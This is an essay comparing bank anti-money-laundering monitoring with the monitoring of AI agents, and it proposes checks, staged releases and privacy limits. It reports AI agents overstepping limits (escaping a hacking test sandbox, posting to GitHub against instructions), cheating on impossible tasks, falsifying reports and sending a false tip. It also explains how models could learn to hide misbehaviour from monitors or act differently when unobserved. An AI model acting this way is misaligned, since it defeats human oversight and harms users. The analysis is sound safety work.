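Outside experts can look for gaps in monitoring before they cause harm. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several previously unknown gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has found that newer models are harder to monitor than older ones, so a monitor that worked well last year may perform worse this year even if nobody has changed it.

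### Checks that would have exposed the failures earlier

Fairly simple checks would have revealed most of these failures. The table lists a check for each failure, with the earliest date it could plausibly have worked.

| Failure | Check | When it could have worked |
|---|---|---|
| TD Bank left out whole types of transaction | Compare each day's total in the bank's main records with the total that reached the monitor | 2008, when the system started |
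| NatWest recorded cash as cheques | Deposit a known amount of cash and see how the monitor records it | Within days of the first error |
| Commonwealth Bank's reports stopped | Compare the number of large cash deposits with the number of reports | Within weeks of the coding error |
| U.S. Bank capped its alerts | Send the results of below-threshold tests to the board and the regulator | November 2011 |
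| Danske Bank was slow to act on a warning | Have someone outside the branch investigate, with the power to freeze accounts | December 2013 |
| OpenAI's monitor did not cover the hacking test | Compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored ones | Before the test began |
| OpenAI's staff let the test continue | Ask whether the agents had stayed within the test's limits | June 27, two weeks before the breach |
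| Anthropic found the false tip late | List every form that test agents send to outside websites, and review the list each morning | July 19, the day after the tip |

Comparing totals is probably the most useful check for the effort involved, because it requires no knowledge of crime or of how models misbehave. If TD Bank's main records showed 100 million transactions in a month and the monitor had received eight million, the bank would have known that something was wrong without examining any customers. An AI developer can do the same with its computing bills. If agents used a million hours of computing time last week and the monitored sessions account for 900,000, the developer should find out what happened in the other 100,000.

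Matching totals don't prove that the data are correct, since NatWest's cash deposits did reach the monitor, but with the wrong label. Catching such errors requires test cases with known answers. A bank could make test transactions every week, one for each type of payment, and check that each arrives with the right label. Some should be large enough to set off an alert. If the labelling failed at a random time, the bank would find out after three or four days on average, whereas Commonwealth Bank took about three years to discover its coding error.

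Developers can run similar tests in every environment where real agents work by having an agent do something forbidden but harmless, such as opening a fake password file. If no alert arrives, either the monitor isn't running there or it has stopped working. If OpenAI had tried this in its ExploitGym environment, it would probably have found that its chain-of-thought monitor wasn't covering that environment.

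Anyone checking thresholds should also look for rules that almost never raise an alert. Fewer than ten alerts on a service that handles 3.7 million payments a month should at least have led someone at TD Bank to compare the rule with Zelle's payment limits, which would have taken a few minutes.

To keep warnings from being dismissed, responders should have to justify continuing a test rather than stopping it. On June 27, OpenAI's responders needed a reason to stop the test. Under rules the company has since adopted, they would have to pause the activity unless they could show that a serious alert was false. This is an improvement, but the alert that day was true and had a familiar explanation, which a tired engineer might still accept as enough reason to continue. The instructions for each test should therefore list the systems the agents may touch. If an agent touches any other system, the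 run should stop, even if everyone knows which agent did it.

OpenAI could also have found one cause of the trouble before any agent left the sandbox. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to each other. Removing the impossible tasks, or telling agents that they could give up, would have given them less reason to cheat by looking for answers elsewhere while the monitor wasn't running, though it would not have made them honest.

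Several of these institutions had already run a check and ignored the result. U.S. Bank knew how much it was missing below its thresholds, and TD Bank had learned from its own review in 2017 that it lacked ACH monitoring. At both banks, the people who received the results would have had to find the money to fix the problem. The results of each check should therefore also go to someone who doesn't control that budget, such as a board committee or an outside auditor. Each check should also have a deadline for someone to fix the problem or explain in writing why it can wait.

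## Whether the banking model works and carries over to AI

A bank could pass all of these checks, file every report on time and still have no effect on crime. Anti-money-laundering rules are supposed to make crime pay less and criminals easier to catch. More than 50 years after the Bank Secrecy Act, researchers still can't say how well the rules do this.

### How much criminal money the rules catch

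Pol (2020) gives the harshest estimate in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, finding that the rules have less than a 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. According to Pol's rounded figures, quoted in the blog post *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), the authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

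Other estimates are nearly as low. *Anti-Money Laundering: Opportunities for Improvement* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) cites a United Nations figure of 0.2 percent from 2011 and a Europol figure of 1.1 percent from 2016, the highest it mentions.

The authorities know roughly how much they seize, but estimates of how much criminals make are largely guesswork, and Pol admits that the data are too poor for definitive findings. Still, the estimates would have to be enormously wrong for the share seized to be large. Even if criminals made only $1 trillion a year, the $3 billion seized would be 0.3 percent of it.

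A low share of criminal money seized doesn't prove that the rules fail, though. Suppose criminals in a country make $100 billion a year and the police seize $1 billion, or 1 percent. If stricter rules then deter half of the crime and the police seize $250 million of the remaining $50 billion, the share falls to 0.5 percent even though there is half as much crime.

Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, argue that nobody has the data to tell whether the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing work. No credible estimates exist of how much money criminals launder, or of most of the harms the rules are meant to prevent, and hardly anyone has tried to measure whether a particular rule achieves its goal. Even a reliably measured fall in laundering would be hard to interpret, because criminals might be spending their cash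 directly instead.

By Pol's figures, the rules cost $300 billion and criminals take in $3 trillion. If each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, the rules would have to prevent about a tenth of that crime to pay for themselves. But a dollar earned from trafficking children surely does far more harm than a dollar earned from untaxed cigarettes, so the true break-even point could be much lower or higher. Without the missing data, nobody knows whether the rules prevent enough crime to reach it.

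### What investigators gain

Judge and Kashyap conclude that the rules clearly do some good compared with having none. They cite the surveys showing that investigators use bank reports, and a US Justice Department programme against foreign corruption that had helped recover about $1.7 billion by the end of 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine, FinCEN analysed 7,000 reports and found 454 about oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions. Most of the 454 referred to FinCEN's earlier guidance, which suggests that the guidance had helped banks recognise what to report.

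There is less evidence for deterrence. In 2009 the Internal Revenue Service offered reduced penalties to taxpayers who disclosed secret offshore accounts. Over the following years, more than 100,000 people used this and related programmes, and the government collected over $11 billion. Many of them presumably feared that the authorities would find the accounts anyway, but the sum also shows how much people had managed to hide.

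International inspectors tend to rate the American system well. FATF visited the United States in March 2026 for its latest evaluation, FATF (2026). *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that FATF found a mature and highly capable financial system, with weaknesses in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) puts more weight on the weaknesses. In 2016, FATF had already criticised the lack of information about companies' owners. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. Judge and Kashyap warn that FATF evaluators often work within the system they are judging.

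The experience of banks therefore gives AI developers good reason to keep logs and write clear reports, since investigators use both, but much less reason to expect that monitoring will prevent harm.

Developers can test whether a monitor prevents harm by running an experiment that would be very difficult for a bank. For minor faults, such as agents that overwrite files without asking, a developer could let its monitor interrupt the agent in a random half of sessions and only record alerts in the other half. If users lost files in 40 of every 100,000 sessions where the monitor only recorded alerts, and in 10 of every 100,000 where it could interrupt, the monitor would have prevented about three quarters of the losses. It would be wrong to run this experiment with dangerous faults, but running it with minor ones would still provide a control group, which research on money laundering has almost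 always lacked.

### FinCEN's plan to judge programmes by effectiveness

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed to "fundamentally reform" the rules for banks' programmes to improve outcomes. The agency had already asked for comments in 2020 on defining an effective programme partly as one that gives the authorities highly useful information. It proposed new rules in 2024 but never finalised them.

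Under the 2026 proposal, a bank has an effective programme if it both establishes and maintains one that meets the rule's requirements. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, to establish a programme, a bank needs reasonably designed controls based on its risks, a compliance officer in the United States, staff training and independent testing. To maintain it, the bank must carry it out "in all material respects". If a bank has established its programme properly, regulators would take serious action over poor maintenance only for a "significant or systemic failure".

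That would still cover the worst cases. One of FinCEN's examples is a monitoring system that fails to capture "material volumes or types of transactions", as happened at TD Bank. Another is a bank that keeps ignoring signs of a seriously deficient programme because it lacks resources.

FinCEN would also consider whether a bank had given law enforcement highly useful information, or had used AI and other new tools with demonstrable results. Other federal bank regulators would usually have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action against a bank.

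The comment period closed on June 9. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other regulators in April, proposed matching rules on July 7. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the whole package as proposed. FinCEN wants the rule to take effect 12 months after it becomes final, so banks will probably not have to comply before late 2027.

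The proposal improves on counting alerts and reports, but it wouldn't show whether banks reduce crime. Regulators would assess the design of a bank's programme, how faithfully the bank carries it out and how useful the bank's information is. They would also treat poor execution of a well-designed programme more leniently than poor design. AI regulators should be wary of copying that leniency. OpenAI had a capable monitor in July 2026, but its agents broke into Hugging Face because nobody had connected the monitor to the test.

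### Developers monitor their own product

The conflict of interest that discourages developers from reporting incidents also affects how they monitor their own models. A developer that confirms an alert may have to delay a launch, so it has a reason to explain the alert away.

Williams and Scurrell argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that this pressure leads companies to design evaluations that confirm a model is ready instead of finding as many failures as possible. They also cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9 percent of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they used. Many of these organisations use AI without developing it, so the figures don't describe the large developers, but they suggest that developers can't count on their customers to notice problems.

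*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a remedy from another part of finance. American stockbrokers fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them under government supervision. A similar body for AI could require every developer to meet the same safety standards, so that companies would not lose customers to less careful competitors. The proposal focuses on tests before release, but the body could also set standards for monitoring.

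The proposal acknowledges that the industry might capture such a body, but notes that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. That is a fair point, but capture would be a bigger danger for an AI body than for FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, whereas an AI body might have ten members, who would know exactly which of them each rule would hurt. Independent directors would need a clear majority, and the body's staff would need direct access to the logs.

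### One fault can affect millions of sessions

If a bank has 10,000 customers, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of being a money launderer, it should expect one launderer, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4 percent. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a fault that ruins every session, the expected number of bad sessions in 10,000 is also one, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

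Real faults usually appear only under certain conditions, but those conditions can occur in many places on the same day. Williams and Scurrell note that when a few companies dominate the market, one model's errors reach all kinds of users at the same time.

When a developer confirms that an agent falsified its report, it learns something about every copy of the model, whereas a bank learns little about other bakers from one dishonest baker. The developer should therefore respond differently from a bank and immediately search other sessions, even if the first case did no harm.

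The developer should also release new versions gradually. Suppose a fault occurs once in 50,000 sessions and people start 10 million sessions a day. A full release would produce about 200 failures on the first day. If the developer first gave the new version to 1 percent of users, it should expect two failures that day, with about an 86 percent chance of at least one. It could then stop the release before the other 99 percent were exposed, provided its monitoring detected the failure.

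### Developers can repair the model

When a bank drops a customer, the customer can try another bank. A developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model, and the change applies to every session on the developer's own computers, though not to open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. This is a major advantage over a bank, and it makes good monitoring more valuable because one discovery can prevent thousands of later failures.

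OpenAI used this advantage with the long-running internal model that posted its work to GitHub against instructions. OpenAI says its pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures. During the pause, the company turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's training, and added the new monitor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI considers this a good example of learning from gradual deployment.

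In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pause but warns that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch may remove the visible failures but not their cause, so that the next failure appears only when the model is more capable.

A developer can partly test whether a repair is superficial. If it finds 30 failures of one kind, it could use 20 to design the repair and keep the other 10 secret from the people designing it. A repair that fixes only the first 20 is probably superficial. Even a repair that fixes all 30 may fail on a kind of problem nobody has seen, so Mowshowitz's concern remains.

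Withdrawing a model can also do harm. If a hospital uses it to sort urgent messages, a sudden shutdown could delay treatment. Developers should keep an older version ready, as OpenAI did when it reversed the GPT-4o update, and important customers should know how they would work without the model.

### AI harm can take minutes

The bakery's bank could take six weeks from alert to report because money laundering often continues for months and investigators want to see the pattern. An AI agent that deletes a company's records may finish in under a minute, so a report a month later could help only other companies.

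Banks already act quickly where they have to, declining suspicious card payments within seconds and investigating afterwards. AI developers need both an automatic check that can stop an action and a slower investigation to learn why the agent attempted it.

Checking every action would be slow, but few actions are hard to undo, and checks can be limited to those. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions at ten seconds each, or about 28 hours in total. If 1 percent of the actions are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money, and an automatic check takes five seconds, the checks add about eight minutes. If one in ten of those checks also needs a person to spend ten minutes on it, that adds another 100 minutes. Most users would accept this delay for a job that could otherwise destroy their records.

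This works only if the developer correctly sorts the agent's actions by whether they can be reversed. Editing a test file is usually harmless, but editing the settings that control who can log in may be hard to reverse. When the developer isn't sure, it should treat the action as irreversible.

### Why monitoring results should stay out of training

A bank would be glad if its customers stopped doing whatever triggers alerts, but an AI developer has to be more careful, because a model penalised in training for every alert may learn to hide its behaviour.

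To see how far this could mislead the developer, suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times in training, 900 times openly and 100 times in ways that hide it. The monitor catches 90 percent of the open cases and 10 percent of the hidden ones. If training removes exactly the behaviour that the monitor catches, the numbers change like this:

| | Open cases | Hidden cases | Share the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
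| At the start | 900 | 100 | 82% |
| After one round | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 9 | 81 | 18% |

Misbehaviour has fallen by 91 percent, a real improvement, but alerts have fallen by 98 percent, from 820 to about 16, so the model looks safer than it is. Most of the remaining misbehaviour is hidden, and the monitor now misses more than four out of five cases.

Real training can also affect the hidden cases. It would remove them if the system learned to be honest in general, but add to them if the system learned that hiding works.

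OpenAI therefore keeps individual monitoring results out of its training rewards. It also aims not to grade its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, though it has sometimes graded them by accident. Its evidence made it less concerned about those incidents, but it expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

This policy doesn't remove the pressure completely. When developers use failures to design new training, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, they still push the model away from behavior the monitor can detect. If they train five versions and release the one with the fewest alerts, they may be choosing the one that best hides its misbehavior. The effect should be weaker than if they rewarded the model after every session. Even so, developers should keep at least one monitor that has no influence on training or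 on the choice of model. If that monitor finds far more problems than the others, the model has probably learned to evade the others.

A model can also behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. Researchers at OpenAI point out that such a model might misbehave when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is. For example, it might infer from the presence of sensitive data that the developer is less likely to keep a log. A developer could test for this by giving the model the same invented task with and without a notice that the developer will keep no records, then comparing the model's behavior.

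### What monitoring exposes about users

A developer's computers have to process a conversation to answer it. With monitoring, software also searches the text for signs of harm, and the company may keep the text for longer, let staff read it, or give it to the police. Someone who accepts the software search may strongly object to the company giving the text to the police.

The text may describe an illness, an affair or a plan to leave a job. It may also describe people who never consented, such as a patient whose doctor asks for a second opinion or a colleague someone is complaining about. People who know that staff might read such things may stop asking questions, including some who need the answers.

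Most people whose conversations are flagged for human review will have done nothing wrong. If a monitor flags one in 100,000 conversations, and 10 percent of those are harmful, reviewers will read 1,000 of every 100 million conversations, and 900 of those will be innocent. Reducing false alarms therefore also protects privacy. An AI reviewer that correctly clears half of the innocent conversations before a human sees them would keep 450 from being read by a stranger.

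With aggregation, as in Anthropic's Clio, staff don't read what most users wrote. But summaries can reveal secrets about a small group. If a firm with 30 employees learns that six of them asked a chatbot about harassment claims this month, its managers may be able to guess who they were. And to stop an individual attacker, someone still has to find the account and look at what its owner did.

Retention limits reduce how many conversations a thief, a court or a curious employee can obtain. A developer that handles a million conversations a day could expose 30 million in a single leak if it deletes them after 30 days, and 730 million if it keeps them for two years. A 30-day limit doesn't protect the most recent 30 days of conversations, or copies the developer keeps because the monitor flagged them.

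Deleting logs early also destroys evidence. Anthropic discovered its model's false homicide tip after 72 days, and a 30-day limit would have erased the log six weeks before that. However, that log came from Anthropic's own test and contained no customer's conversation. Developers can keep records of their internal tests for years and delete private conversations much sooner. For customers' agents, they could keep a list of actions, such as which files the agent deleted, for longer than the conversation itself. Such a list can still be sensitive, but it usually reveals less than the conversation.

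A developer could restrict access to conversations by requiring a written reason and a second person's approval, and by recording each time someone opens one. This discourages staff from looking up a former partner or a celebrity. It doesn't protect users from hackers who steal the right password, or from a court order. Restricted records can also leak, as happened in banking. US law makes suspicious activity reports confidential, but in 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents, most of them such reports.

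None of these measures prevents a company or a government from deciding later to look for more. Judge and Kashyap describe the history of American money laundering rules as largely a "one-way ratchet", in which the rules' aims and reach keep growing. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the 1970s, and because nobody has raised it for inflation, it now catches far more ordinary transactions. Judge and Kashyap also cite Tino Cuéllar's finding that prosecutors in the 1990s often used money laundering charges to lengthen the sentences of low-level drug offenders.

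An AI developer could make the same mistake by building a system to find people making biological weapons and later using it to look for tax evaders. The developer should therefore publish what its monitors look for, have an outsider confirm this, and set a date for each kind of search to end unless someone can show that it still works. These steps would limit the growth of monitoring, but would not reverse it if the public demanded more monitoring after a disaster.

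Judge and Kashyap think that catching criminals, protecting civil liberties and letting everyone use a bank eventually conflict, but that the American system could improve on all three before it has to trade one for another. The same is probably true of AI. A developer that replaces a crude monitor with a more accurate one can catch more attackers and read fewer private conversations.

### What drug safety and aviation do better

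Banking rules assume that someone is trying to avoid detection. Much of the harm from AI involves no such person, and other industries have more experience than banking with products that fail by themselves.

Regulators approve a new drug after trials, then keep collecting reports of side effects. If no one in a trial of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the trial can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. The trial may also include few elderly or pregnant people. Williams and Scurrell consider this monitoring after approval the closest comparison for AI harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

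Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Analysts then check whether the problem appears unusually often among the reports for that drug:

ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the problem / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

An AI authority could do the same with models. If 20 of 200 reports about one model described agents that falsely claimed to have finished their work, compared with 50 of 2,000 reports about other models, the ratio would be 10 percent divided by 2.5 percent, or 4. That would be a good reason to investigate, but not proof, because a newspaper story about the model could have prompted people to report it.

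Comparing reports in this way also avoids relying on simple totals, which can rise even when the rate of incidents falls. Williams and Scurrell cite counts from the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The total more than doubled, but if people used AI five times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the rate of incidents would have fallen by about half.

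*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reporting system for harmful events because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious outcome. It adds that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new powers over AI. For instance, a medical regulator could respond to reports of a chatbot that gives wrong doses.

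Drug surveillance has limits as a model for AI. A drug stays the same for years, while a chatbot may change every few weeks, so each report would have to identify the exact version. Requiring surveillance may also achieve little. Williams and Scurrell cite a study in which only 9 percent of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

Aviation offers a better model than banking for handling faults in agents. Regulators certify an aircraft's design and oversee its safety throughout its working life. If investigators find a cracked part in one aircraft, the regulator can order every airline that flies the same type to inspect or replace that part. This approach suits AI because copies of a model share their faults. An authority that learned that an agent had escaped from a test could order every company using that model to close the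 same gap within days. Confidential reporting of near misses, as in aviation, would also help, for the reasons given earlier.

Full certification suits AI less well. Aircraft designs change slowly enough for regulators to examine them in detail, but an AI authority that took a year to certify each version would be approving models that had already been replaced. It could instead certify the developer's process for testing and monitoring changes, and inspect a few changes without warning.

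The methods of aviation and drug safety work best for accidents and honest mistakes, because pilots rarely want to crash and a drug can't try to deceive its regulator. Banks' methods are more relevant to users who want to build weapons or steal money, because banks have spent decades watching people who change their behaviour to avoid the rules. A deceptive model could be in millions of places at once, like a faulty aircraft part, and also try to avoid detection, like a money launderer.
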